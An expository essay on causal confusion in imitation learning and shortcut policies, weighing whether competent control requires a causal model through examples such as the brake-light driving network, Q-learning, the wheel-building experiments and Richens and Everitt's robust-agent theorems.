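# Causal confusion and shortcut policies: can control succeed without causal understanding?

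## Policies, causal models and shortcuts: what the dispute is about

Causal confusion is a mistake that can arise when a machine learns a task by copying an expert. The learner treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action, or results from it, as the cue for acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The network's input is an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts the recorded action well, and the network can reach a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it drives badly. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the car keeps going. A second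 network of the same design drives well with the dashboard masked out of its image, even though it has less information.

The light is an effect of braking, but the network with the full image used it as if it were a cause. The case can be used to argue that acting well takes causal understanding, or to argue the opposite, since that network matched the expert closely without such understanding. Which conclusion follows, if either, depends on what "acting well" and "understanding causes" mean, and writers on the question use both phrases in several ways.

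### Policies and how machines learn them

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of each action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. Thermostats and chess programs both have policies. The definition does not require the agent to represent anything.

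Behavioural cloning fits such a rule to an expert's recorded behaviour by ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to maximise the sum of log π_θ(a | h, g) over all the recorded moments, which makes the expert's actions as probable as possible under the policy. The objective measures only agreement with the recordings, not why the expert acted or what happened as a result.

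In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a reward instead of an expert. It acts, receives a number that measures how well things are going, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total. A model-based learner also has a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, and it uses this model to try out candidate actions before taking any. A model-free learner is built without a world model and adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how much reward to expect from each situation, directly from experience. It may still learn something equivalent to a world model, and much of the dispute depends on whether it does.

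Zhu points out that "world model" is a loose term. Some authors apply it to video generators that predict the next frame without taking actions as input. Such a generator captures what tends to come next, which is different from what would happen if the agent did something. A model used to answer questions about control has to take the action as an input.

### Shift, regret and two ways of testing

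A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of a policy's training and the conditions of its use. Snow or a new city can cause one. Behavioural cloning causes one even on the same roads in the same weather, because the expert chose the actions during the recordings and the policy chooses them afterwards. A slightly late turn takes the car to a part of the lane where the expert never was, so the policy has no good example to follow and errors can compound. In the brake-light case, the shift also changes what the light indicates, from what a competent driver has just done to what the network has just done.

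Regret measures how far an agent's expected result falls short of the best achievable. If U is the quantity to be maximized and π* is the best policy, the regret of a policy π is δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π]. If a delivery robot completes 80 routes in 100 and the best policy would complete 95, its regret is 15 routes per hundred. Regret is defined only for given conditions, since the best policy for dry roads may be a poor one for ice.

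Engineers test driving policies in two ways. Open-loop testing compares a policy's outputs with recorded actions in states that the expert reached, while closed-loop testing lets the policy act and scores it in the states its own actions lead to. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this difference as one structural reason why the two kinds of score disagree. Closed-loop tests are more faithful, but safety concerns confine them to simulation, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), and they are slow and expensive to run.

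Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree widely. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving systems. The system that strayed least from the expert's recorded path had the second-worst closed-loop driving score, and the system with the best driving score ranked fourth for closeness to that path. Newer open-loop scores, which check for collisions and progress along the route, predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from only eight systems.

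### Seeing and doing

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables that it directly affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a small example. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency (K), but she can't tell when. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana on her way to work (B) and likely to get a migraine (M). So arrows run from K to B and from K to M, and no arrow joins B and M. She is deficient on 20% of days. The probabilities of a banana and of a migraine are each 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on all other days.

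Suppose someone watches Cheryl for a long time and records what happens. She eats a banana on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and on 18% of days she eats one while deficient. On days when she eats a banana, the probability that she is deficient is therefore 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.65. On days without a banana, the probability of a migraine is only about 0.12. Both migraine probabilities are values of P(M | B), the probability of a migraine given whether Cheryl was observed to eat a banana.

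Suppose a coin flip now decides whether she eats a banana. The coin flip is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(B=1). The arrow from K to B disappears from the graph, and everything else stays in place. Whether she eats the banana no longer depends on her potassium, so the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way. P(M=1 | B=1) is still about 0.65, but someone deciding whether to eat a banana needs P(M=1 | do(B=1)), which is 0.26.

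A causal model yields numbers of this interventional kind as well as the observed frequencies. Observation alone often can't supply one. An observer who recorded only bananas and migraines would get the same figures in a world where bananas caused migraines, and couldn't tell the two worlds apart by watching longer.

The brake light fits the same pattern. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the common cause of the expert's braking and the light. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is high. If a mechanic switched the light on by hand, the expert would ignore it, and P(brake | do(light on)) would equal the expert's ordinary rate of braking. De Haan and colleagues propose essentially this experiment as the way to tell that the light is not a cause.

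### Three senses of "causal understanding"

In its most modest sense, causal understanding means that a policy uses the features that determine the right action, as a driver does who brakes for the pedestrian and ignores the brake light. *GABRIL* (2025), a paper on using human gaze to train imitators, separates the variables that an optimal agent needs for its decision, such as a traffic light, from those that only correlate with the right decision, such as the brake light. The latter are called spurious correlates, and a policy that scores well in training by relying on one is a shortcut policy.

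De Haan and colleagues use a slightly different criterion, under which the policy should depend only on the causes of the *expert's* action. For a flawless expert this makes no difference. But if the expert always slows down at a certain billboard out of habit, the billboard causes the expert's action even though it has no bearing on the right one. Both versions concern only what the policy's output depends on, so a hard-wired reflex could meet either one without predicting anything.

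Causal understanding can also mean being able to predict the effects of one's own actions, for instance that pressing the pedal at this speed stops the car within so many metres. A world model provides this ability. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. Because an action is an intervention, this is causal knowledge, but it covers only the part of the world that the agent's actions affect. A learner can easily get these probabilities wrong when it learns from records of someone else's behaviour. If it treated Cheryl's diary as data about actions and their results, it would wrongly predict a migraine after a banana with probability 0.65, because a hidden cause influenced both the recorded action and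 the recorded result. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent observes the full state of its environment.

The most demanding sense of causal understanding includes knowing how variables in the environment affect one another, even where the agent plays no part. Richens and Everitt (2024) use this sense in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. Because the doctor cannot experiment with random decisions, he or she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and their symptoms are related.

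Cheryl's case shows how far this goes beyond a world model of one's own actions. After enough coin flips, she knows that bananas don't affect her migraines, which is all she needs to know to choose breakfast. But she needs the whole graph to work out that correcting the deficiency would lower the probability of a migraine from 0.26 to 0.1.

"Having a model" can also mean different things. An engineer may mean having a separate component that produces predictions. Richens and Everitt mean that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who could see what the agent would choose under enough different conditions could reconstruct the model from those choices. An agent might fit that description without computing a prediction, so someone can deny that agents need a model in the engineer's sense without contradicting Richens and Everitt.

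### Training competence and robust competence

Training competence is high closed-loop performance in the conditions of training, while robust competence is high closed-loop performance across a stated range of shifts. The range has to be stated because a policy that copes with rain may fail in fog. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an agent robustly capable only if its policy is optimal under every distributional shift, an extreme definition that is convenient for proofs. Richens and Everitt also consider a weaker standard, which requires the agent's regret to stay below some bound after each of a large set of interventions on the environment. A shift can also change the task but not the environment, as when a kitchen robot gets an order for a new dish.

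By these definitions, the brake-light car has neither kind of competence. Its low error was measured in open loop, and it failed once it had to drive, so this example alone cannot show that a machine can control something well without understanding causes. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, earns its training reward in closed loop. If it does so by following a spurious correlate, it has both training competence and a shortcut policy.

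### The disputed claim

The claim that competent control requires causal understanding can mean several things. De Haan and colleagues defend one version, that a policy maximally robust to distribution shift must rely solely on the true causes of the expert's actions. The causal graph they want the imitator to find links observations to the expert's action and leaves out how the rest of the world works.

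Richens and Everitt tie robust competence to the most demanding kind of understanding. They write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a causal model of the underlying system. Richens and colleagues make a claim about world models, and they consider success at many different goals within one unchanging environment. In the terms above, this is robust competence under shifts in the task.

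The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an older and broader claim in 1970. Their good regulator theorem holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites it as the classical statement of the idea. As usually read, the theorem would make a model necessary even for training competence. Richens and Everitt object that it shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that such a function could be trivial.

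The best-known denial that either kind of competence requires a world model comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In 1991 he proposed that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, with no need to learn explicit representations. He can still accept the claim about features, since a robot without representations can respond to the right things.

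Replies to these claims take three positions. The first is that control needs no causal model, because continual feedback from the world can take its place. The second is that competent control requires a causal model, at least where the control has to stay competent when conditions change. The third is that the causal knowledge an agent needs depends on the range of goals and conditions it has to handle.

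## The view that control needs no causal model

In the 1980s, most mobile robots built a map of the room from camera images, searched the map for a route and then drove along it. This was slow, and the plan could fail if someone moved a chair in the meantime. Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that robots would do better without the map, because the room already contains every fact that a map could record and a robot can get the ones it needs by looking again.

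Brooks describes a robot with three layers of control. The lowest layer prevents collisions. It treats each sonar echo as a repelling force, stronger for nearer objects, and stops the robot if something is dead ahead. The next layer makes the robot wander by choosing a random heading about every ten seconds. The top layer looks for distant places, steers towards them and corrects the heading after the lowest layer has pushed the robot aside. If a person steps into its path, the robot swerves and then resumes its course without identifying the person or predicting where they will go. It has no central description of the room.

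Feedback can replace a causal model. A thermostat that switches the heater on below 20 degrees keeps the room warm whether the cold comes from an open window or a frosty night, while a controller that calculated the heating in advance would have to account for the window. Feedback works as long as corrections come fast enough and mistakes are reversible. It is less useful for a robot at the top of a staircase, which may not be able to correct a misstep before it falls.

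One could object that the thermostat works only because its designer knew that heaters warm rooms. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will make a cold room colder. Brooks likewise decided in advance that his robot should turn away from a close echo. He can answer that his claim is about what the robot has to contain, and the designer's knowledge is not inside the robot. But this doesn't explain how a controller could acquire the right wiring without a designer.

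*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical article that shares its main title with Brooks's paper, quotes a later statement in which he calls it "invalid" to read him as rejecting every kind of internal model. He rejected the traditional representation schemes of artificial intelligence and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". So his position is compatible with a robot that remembers a few useful facts about its surroundings.

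Richens and colleagues reject Brooks's conclusion, but they concede that accurate models of real systems can be extremely hard to learn and that an agent that plans with a model is limited by the model's accuracy. They also say that his view has "largely been borne out" by model-free agents that generalise across many tasks. But they add that such agents may learn implicit world models, and that some may even plan.

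### How Q-learning works

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, shows how a controller can learn good behaviour from reward alone. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action the learner observes a reward r and a new state s′, and it changes a single entry:

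Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the entry, based on the reward and next state just observed. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

Suppose a cleaning robot is always in either a kitchen or a corridor. It can clean, which leaves it where it is, or move, which takes it to the other place. Cleaning the kitchen earns 10 points each time, and everything else earns nothing. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let all four entries start at zero.

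The robot happens to clean while it is in the kitchen. It earns 10 and stays there, so the update is:

Q(kitchen, clean) = 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 5

Later it is in the corridor and happens to move. It earns nothing but arrives in the kitchen, where the best entry is now 5:

Q(corridor, move) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

In the corridor, moving now has a higher value than cleaning, even though moving has never earned a point. The value of the kitchen has passed back to the action that leads there. With enough practice in both places, the entries settle at these values:

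| State | Clean | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 100 | 81 |
| Corridor | 81 | 90 |

The robot picks the action with the highest entry in its row, so it cleans in the kitchen and leaves the corridor, which is the best policy.

A planner with a world model would calculate each entry by listing the possible next states and weighting each one by its probability P(s′ | s, a). Q-learning doesn't need these probabilities because it updates the entry using the next state it observes on each attempt, so common outcomes affect the entry more often than rare ones. Suppose the door sticks on one attempt in five when the robot tries to leave the corridor. With a learning rate that shrinks over time, Q(corridor, move) then settles at about 87.8 instead of 90. This value correctly accounts for the sticking door, although the robot never stores the probability of 0.2. For a task with 1,000 states and 10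 actions, the table has 10,000 entries, while a full list of transition probabilities has 10 million.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the true values, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, through probabilities that do not change.
- Rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1.
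- The learner keeps trying every action in every state, without end.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets this condition.

Once Q-learning's table has converged, choosing the action with the highest entry in each state is an optimal policy. The learner never needs transition probabilities, so the proof shows that optimal control is possible without a world model in the engineer's sense. The proof applies to tables in an unchanging world. It doesn't generally extend to neural networks that estimate the entries, and it doesn't guarantee performance after a distribution shift.

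A table learned for one task need not be a world model, even in the weaker sense that an observer could reconstruct the model from what the agent has learned. In the two-state example, someone who knew the rewards and the discount factor could work backwards from 87.8 to the sticking door. But each entry supplies only one equation, and with 1,000 states there are 999 unknown probabilities behind each entry, so many different worlds would produce the same table.

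### Causal information in the values

The values still depend on causation in one respect. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the philosopher James Woodward the point that classical reinforcement learning can count as a specific and narrow form of causal learning. The learner relates its own actions, which are interventions on the world, to the rewards that follow. A purely associative learner, such as a dog that expects food when a bell rings, gives no special role to its own interventions.

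Suppose a Q-learner chooses each morning whether Cheryl eats a banana. A migraine gives a reward of −1, each day is independent (so γ is 0), and nobody can observe her potassium level. If the learner trains on Cheryl's old diary, its Q-values settle at about −0.65 for eating a banana and −0.12 for skipping it, so it will keep her away from bananas even though they don't cause her migraines. If it chooses by coin flip instead, both Q-values settle at −0.26, which is correct. Both learners use the same update rule and neither has a causal graph, but only the coin-flipping learner has data from interventions. The convergence proof does not cover the diary, because Cheryl's choices there depended on her potassium, which is missing from the recorded state.

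According to Yiu and colleagues, an action is an ideal intervention only if nothing in the system under study causes it, it acts directly on its target, and it affects later variables only through that target. The deliberate actions of real agents often come close enough to support causal conclusions, but a learner whose choices depend on something hidden can go wrong in the same way as the diary.

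Woodward's reading shows that control needs some causal information, but not that it needs a causal model. The coin-flipping learner learns that bananas make no difference to its reward, but nothing about potassium, and its table can predict only reward. Yiu and colleagues say that a classic model-free agent "need not have any internal model of the environment at all". They add that reinforcement learning can be very effective in fixed environments with relatively few dimensions, such as chess, but has much more difficulty in open-ended environments that keep changing.

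### The wheel experiment

The same question comes up about people. Humans may have developed bows and kayaks, which are hard to design, because they reason unusually well about causes. Or they may have copied what worked and kept small improvements over many generations, often without knowing why the changes helped. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the second explanation in 2019 with 140 participants from universities in Lille.

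Each participant tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight with 12 possible positions, which allowed 20,736 different wheels. A wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up easily. A centre of mass above and to the right of the axle gives the wheel a better start, but shifting it there requires moving weights outwards, which raises the inertia.

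The participants worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous participant's last two wheels and their speeds. Pay depended partly on how well the next person did. Each participant then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs tested understanding of inertia and five tested understanding of the centre of mass.

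In the 14 chains that passed on only wheels and speeds, the average speed on a participant's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel travelled at about 154, so the chains closed over 70% of the gap between the first generation's speed and the maximum. Understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. The estimated change in score per generation was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25.

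In another 14 chains, participants also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next person. Speeds rose at a similar rate, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 32 received one that covered either inertia or the centre of mass, and only 6 received one that covered both. People who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced wheel would do. They scored better on inertia than people with no theory and worse on the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. A partial causal model can evidently narrow the range of designs people try, though here it did not make the wheels slower.

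The chains resemble a model-free learner in that speed serves as the reward and good designs survive. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a later review of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes more generally that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for culture to accumulate improvements.

Defenders of technical reasoning disagree. Technical reasoning is an individual's ability to reason, often without words, about the physical properties of objects. Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, complain that most accounts of technological culture emphasise social skills such as teaching and imitation and play down this ability. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, propose that techniques pass faithfully from person to person because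 learners reconstruct them by reasoning rather than copying them blindly. They say this reasoning leads learners towards the best solutions.

The Lyon group also challenged the wheel experiment directly by replicating it. Its paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, points out that the original test offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Participants who expected the three answers to be equally common could have lost about a third of their marks by choosing it. The group built its own wheel, wrote two 24-item tests without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, participants' understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

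The criticism of the test has some force, but I doubt that it can explain the whole difference.

A consistent tendency to pick a wrong answer would lower every generation's score and reduce an upward trend by about a third, but it would not flatten a steep one.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and reproduced the rise in speed. They also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4, and the grades rose by about 0.39 per generation over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the comparison test were associated with neither. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test had a different fault, which was that participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing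 them. However, participants inherited a written theory as well as wheels, so theories and speeds could both have improved down the chain without the theories helping anyone build a faster wheel.

Even the Lille participants had some understanding. They scored above the average of 3.3 out of 10 expected from guessing among three answers, and they tended to place the centre of mass either at the axle or above and to the right of it, which are both sensible choices. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes the researcher Olivier Morin, who objects that imperfect causal understanding is still understanding and that "learners do not tinker at random". The Lille results show that performance can improve a good deal while understanding stays the same, but not how well people with no understanding would have done.

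The task also stayed fixed throughout each chain. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without causal understanding can keep working while the situation stays the same. People have prepared manioc for generations without knowing the causal reasons for the various steps. But if the usual materials run out or an old tool has to serve a new purpose, people will often need to know why the technique worked in order to adapt it.

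### Control without knowledge

In a related debate, philosophers of action ask whether control requires knowledge. A golfer who hopes for a hole in one and gets it usually has not done it intentionally, because too much of the result was luck. Many philosophers explain this by saying that intentional action requires control. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese go further and explain control through knowledge. On their theory, someone controls an action if and only if they know they are doing it, and know this by exercising their knowledge of how to do it.

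Beddor and Pavese give the example of Artemis, who shoots at a lifelike papier-mâché deer. The arrow passes through it and hits a real deer that happens to be behind it. Artemis believes, truly and with good reason, that she is shooting a deer, but she doesn't know it. Beddor and Pavese conclude that hitting the deer was not under her control because she lacked this knowledge.

Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, reply that an agent can have control without knowledge. In their version, Artemis picks one of ten real deer and hits it with a skilful shot. She doesn't know that invisible forcefields protect the other nine. Many philosophers would deny that she knows she is shooting a deer, since she could easily have picked one she would have failed to hit. Yet the forcefields had no effect on the shot she took, which seems as well controlled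 as any other.

Beddor and Pavese could insist that this Artemis does know, but some cases from sport don't depend on that dispute. The golfer Justin Rose led his tour in putting from 10 to 15 feet while sinking 43% of his attempts. He missed more often than he succeeded, so he couldn't know as he putted that he was sinking the ball. Yet it would be implausible to deny that he had control over his putts, since no one on the tour did better from that distance.

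Carter and Shepherd argue that control doesn't require knowing how to do something either. They imagine a skilled baseball hitter, Ichiro, who faces an underhand pitcher for the first time. He has no opinion on whether his usual method will work, but he tries it and makes contact. He didn't know beforehand that this was a way to hit such a pitch, yet his success wasn't luck. Carter and Shepherd suggest that control usually explains know-how, not the reverse. For example, a climber knows how to get up a wall by one route and not by another because he has enough control over the moves on the first.

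This argument supports the no-model view less than it seems to, because someone can lack knowledge and still have a causal model. Carter and Shepherd also discuss a man who changes a light bulb by following instructions that are correct only because of a lucky printing error. He arguably lacks knowledge, but he has an accurate account of what his actions will do. Ichiro is a better example for the no-model view, although his brain may well predict the ball's flight even if he has no opinion about his method.

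The more useful idea for machines is that reliability can exclude luck. Shepherd has argued elsewhere that an agent has control when its behaviour matches its plan in a way that is reliable across a suitable set of circumstances. A policy could meet this reliability condition without having any beliefs. Whether it does depends on which circumstances belong in the set. A shortcut policy may succeed reliably in every training level, but if the set also includes levels where the spurious correlate has moved, that success may be due to luck.

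### The argument from shortcut policies

Shortcut policies seem to offer the no-model view direct evidence. Examples include agents that finish levels of the game CoinRun by running to where the coin always lay in training, or play Pong by following the opponent's paddle. The argument from such cases has two premises:

1. The policy performs well.
2. The policy lacks the relevant causal model.
3. Therefore, performing well does not require the relevant causal model.

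The argument is valid if "performs well" and "the relevant causal model" keep the same meaning throughout, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every competent controller.

De Haan and colleagues would dispute premise 1, because the brake-light car drives badly. They could object similarly to an agent that does well only until the coin moves, since their claim is about policies that are maximally robust to distribution shift.

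Richens and Everitt would also attack premise 1, on narrower grounds. They can grant that the policy has training competence but deny that it has robust competence. To refute them, the argument would need a policy that keeps its regret low across a large set of interventions without having a causal model. A defender of Brooks might cite Brooks's robot, which copes with moved chairs and passing people. Richens and Everitt could reply that if the robot coped with enough such changes, its choices would reveal a causal model that nobody had deliberately built in.

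Anyone who accepts the usual reading of the good regulator theorem has to dispute premise 2. Q-learning makes that position hard to defend, unless "model" is defined so broadly that any successful policy counts as one. Woodward's reading supports a milder objection to the premise, that a policy that learned from its own actions has some causal information about them, even if it relies on the wrong feature of the screen. Defenders of technical reasoning argue similarly about people when they say that the wheel builders understood more than the test could detect.

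Richens and colleagues reject premise 2 for agents that can reach many different multi-step goals, arguing that a world model can be recovered from such an agent's policy. Their objection does not extend to every agent, since they also prove that an agent with only immediate goals need not have learned a world model. Those who think that the causal knowledge an agent needs depends on its range of goals and conditions can accept both premises and object only to extending the conclusion from one narrow task to control in general.

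## The view that competent control requires a causal model

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves much less than its usual reading suggests. If that reading were true, even a thermostat would need a model of the room, and Brooks would be wrong. Later writers have tried to prove something closer to the usual reading.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby consider a system in some state S, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The system might be the weather outside a house, which is cold, mild or hot. The regulator can heat the house, cool it or do nothing, and the outcome is the indoor temperature. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more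 varied.

Suppose the regulator sometimes heats the house in cold weather, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes does nothing, which gives 8. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. So if the entropy is already as low as possible, all the regulator's responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. The regulator might still switch at random between two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby remove this unnecessary variation by keeping one response for each state. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function R = h(S), which they call a model.

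The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that such a "model" may be trivial. If a house is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees without heating or cooling, the best regulator does nothing in any weather. Doing nothing is a constant function of the weather, so it meets the definition but carries no information about the weather. Measuring success by low entropy is also odd, because a house that stays at 5 degrees all year scores as well as one that stays at 20. The regulator also responds directly to the state S, so it never has to infer the state from partial evidence, which is where a model would be most useful.

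Wentworth also proposed a repaired version, in which the regulator receives only partial evidence about the system, must store information from it, and is later given one of many possible goals. If the possible goals are varied enough, the regulator has to store the probability of each state of the system given the evidence, because losing any of that information would make it perform worse on some goal. This is a model in a more familiar sense, but the regulator needs it only because its goals vary.

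*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), by Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci, shows that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The theorem covers robots like Brooks's, which seem to work without any model. But the observer imposes the interpretation from outside, and the beliefs may again be trivial. Brooks could accept this, since he denies only that the robot has to contain a model.

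### What Richens and Everitt assume

Richens and Everitt present their 2024 theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It replaces low entropy with low regret, and requires regret to be low across many changes in the environment instead of in one fixed environment.

Consider an agent that guesses each morning whether a greenhouse vent is open. It earns one point for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. On some mornings a heat lamp is on, which warms the air and makes the vent more likely to open. The agent can see neither the lamp nor the vent.

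Richens and Everitt describe such a task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with extra nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. In the greenhouse diagram, arrows run from the lamp to the vent, and from both the vent and the guess to the utility. If the agent could see a thermometer, an arrow would also run from the thermometer to the guess. The diagram has to include every common cause of its variables, but the agent doesn't have to observe them all.

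The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Examples include holding the vent shut, rewiring the lamp so that it is off whenever it would have been on, and moving an object two metres to the left. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which the gardener chooses among several interventions at random with known probabilities. Richens and Everitt leave out changes that make one variable depend on another, because some of these make sense only for someone who already knows the graph. For instance, making the lamp depend on the vent would create a circle of causes if the vent already depended on the lamp.

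The agent is told which intervention has taken place and answers with a policy. Richens and Everitt make two further assumptions:

- **No mediation.** The agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that goes on to affect its utility. Guessing that the vent is open doesn't open it.
- **Domain dependence.** No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables. This rules out tasks like regulating the perfectly insulated house, where one response is always right and the agent has nothing to learn.

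### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that chooses an optimal policy after every local intervention and every mixture of them. For almost all tasks that meet the two assumptions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect its utility.

In the greenhouse, suppose the vent is normally open on 80% of mornings, so the agent's best guess is "open". The gardener then shuts the vent with probability q and tells the agent the value of q. The vent is now open with probability 0.8(1 − q), and the best guess changes to "shut" when this falls below 0.5, at q = 0.375. An observer who doesn't know how often the vent is normally open can find this point by asking for the agent's guess at many values of q, and then calculate the frequency as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

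To find out whether the lamp affects the vent, the observer repeats the procedure while the gardener keeps the lamp on, and again while the gardener keeps it off.

| Lamp | Guess changes at q = | Recovered probability that the vent is open |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Held on | 0.444 | 0.9 |
| Held off | 0.167 | 0.6 |

The last two probabilities differ, so the lamp affects the vent. The observer can also work out the probability p that the lamp is normally on, because 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.8 gives p = 2/3. The agent has revealed all of this without making any guesses about the lamp.

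The same records could have come from a greenhouse where the causation runs the other way, with a switch on the vent that tends to turn the lamp on. There, the vent would be open on 80% of mornings whether the lamp was held on or off, and the guess would change at 0.375 in both cases. An observer could tell the two greenhouses apart by watching an optimal agent respond to interventions, but not from the records alone.

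The general proof follows the same pattern. Domain dependence guarantees that for any intervention the observer can find another with a different best decision. As the observer mixes more of the second intervention into the first, the expected utility of each decision changes linearly, so the point where the first decision stops being best gives an equation. The observer first finds the probabilities of the variables that affect utility directly, then those of their causes, and so on. At each step the interventions hold the other variables fixed, so the equation has only one unknown.

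The theorem holds for "almost all" tasks, with rare exceptions. Suppose a variable affects the spread of the agent's payoff but not its average. An agent that maximises the average has no reason to respond to that variable, so we can't learn about the variable from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt show that such cases require an exact coincidence in the probabilities and payoffs. If those values were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of such a coincidence would be zero.

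### Imperfect agents and the converse

Theorem 2 shows that if the agent's regret stays below δ after every intervention, the observer can recover an approximate model. The model's errors grow roughly in proportion to δ when δ is small.

In the greenhouse, an agent with a regret bound of 0.02 may give either guess when the probability that the vent is open lies between 0.49 and 0.51. If its guess changes somewhere in that range, the observer's estimate of the true 0.8 falls between 0.784 and 0.816. With a bound of 0.1, the estimate could range from about 0.73 to 0.89. The observer can also miss weak causal links altogether. If the lamp raised the probability of an open vent only from 0.79 to 0.81, the guesses of the agent with the 0.1 bound might not reveal any effect. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables,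 and showed that it could recover the underlying models in practice.

Conversely, by Theorem 3, someone with the true causal model can work out the best policy after any of these interventions, and for any other utility function of the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is small and grows in proportion to the error. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for keeping regret low across local interventions.

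Together, the theorems imply that training for robustness at one task can produce enough information for many others. Suppose an agent only guesses the state of a vent. A gardener who wants the vent open could use the model recovered from those guesses to see that switching the lamp on would help. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that this could help explain how general abilities emerge from narrow training objectives.

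### What follows for shortcut policies

If robust agents must have a causal model, then an agent whose policies don't yield an approximately correct one must exceed the regret bound after at least one of the interventions.

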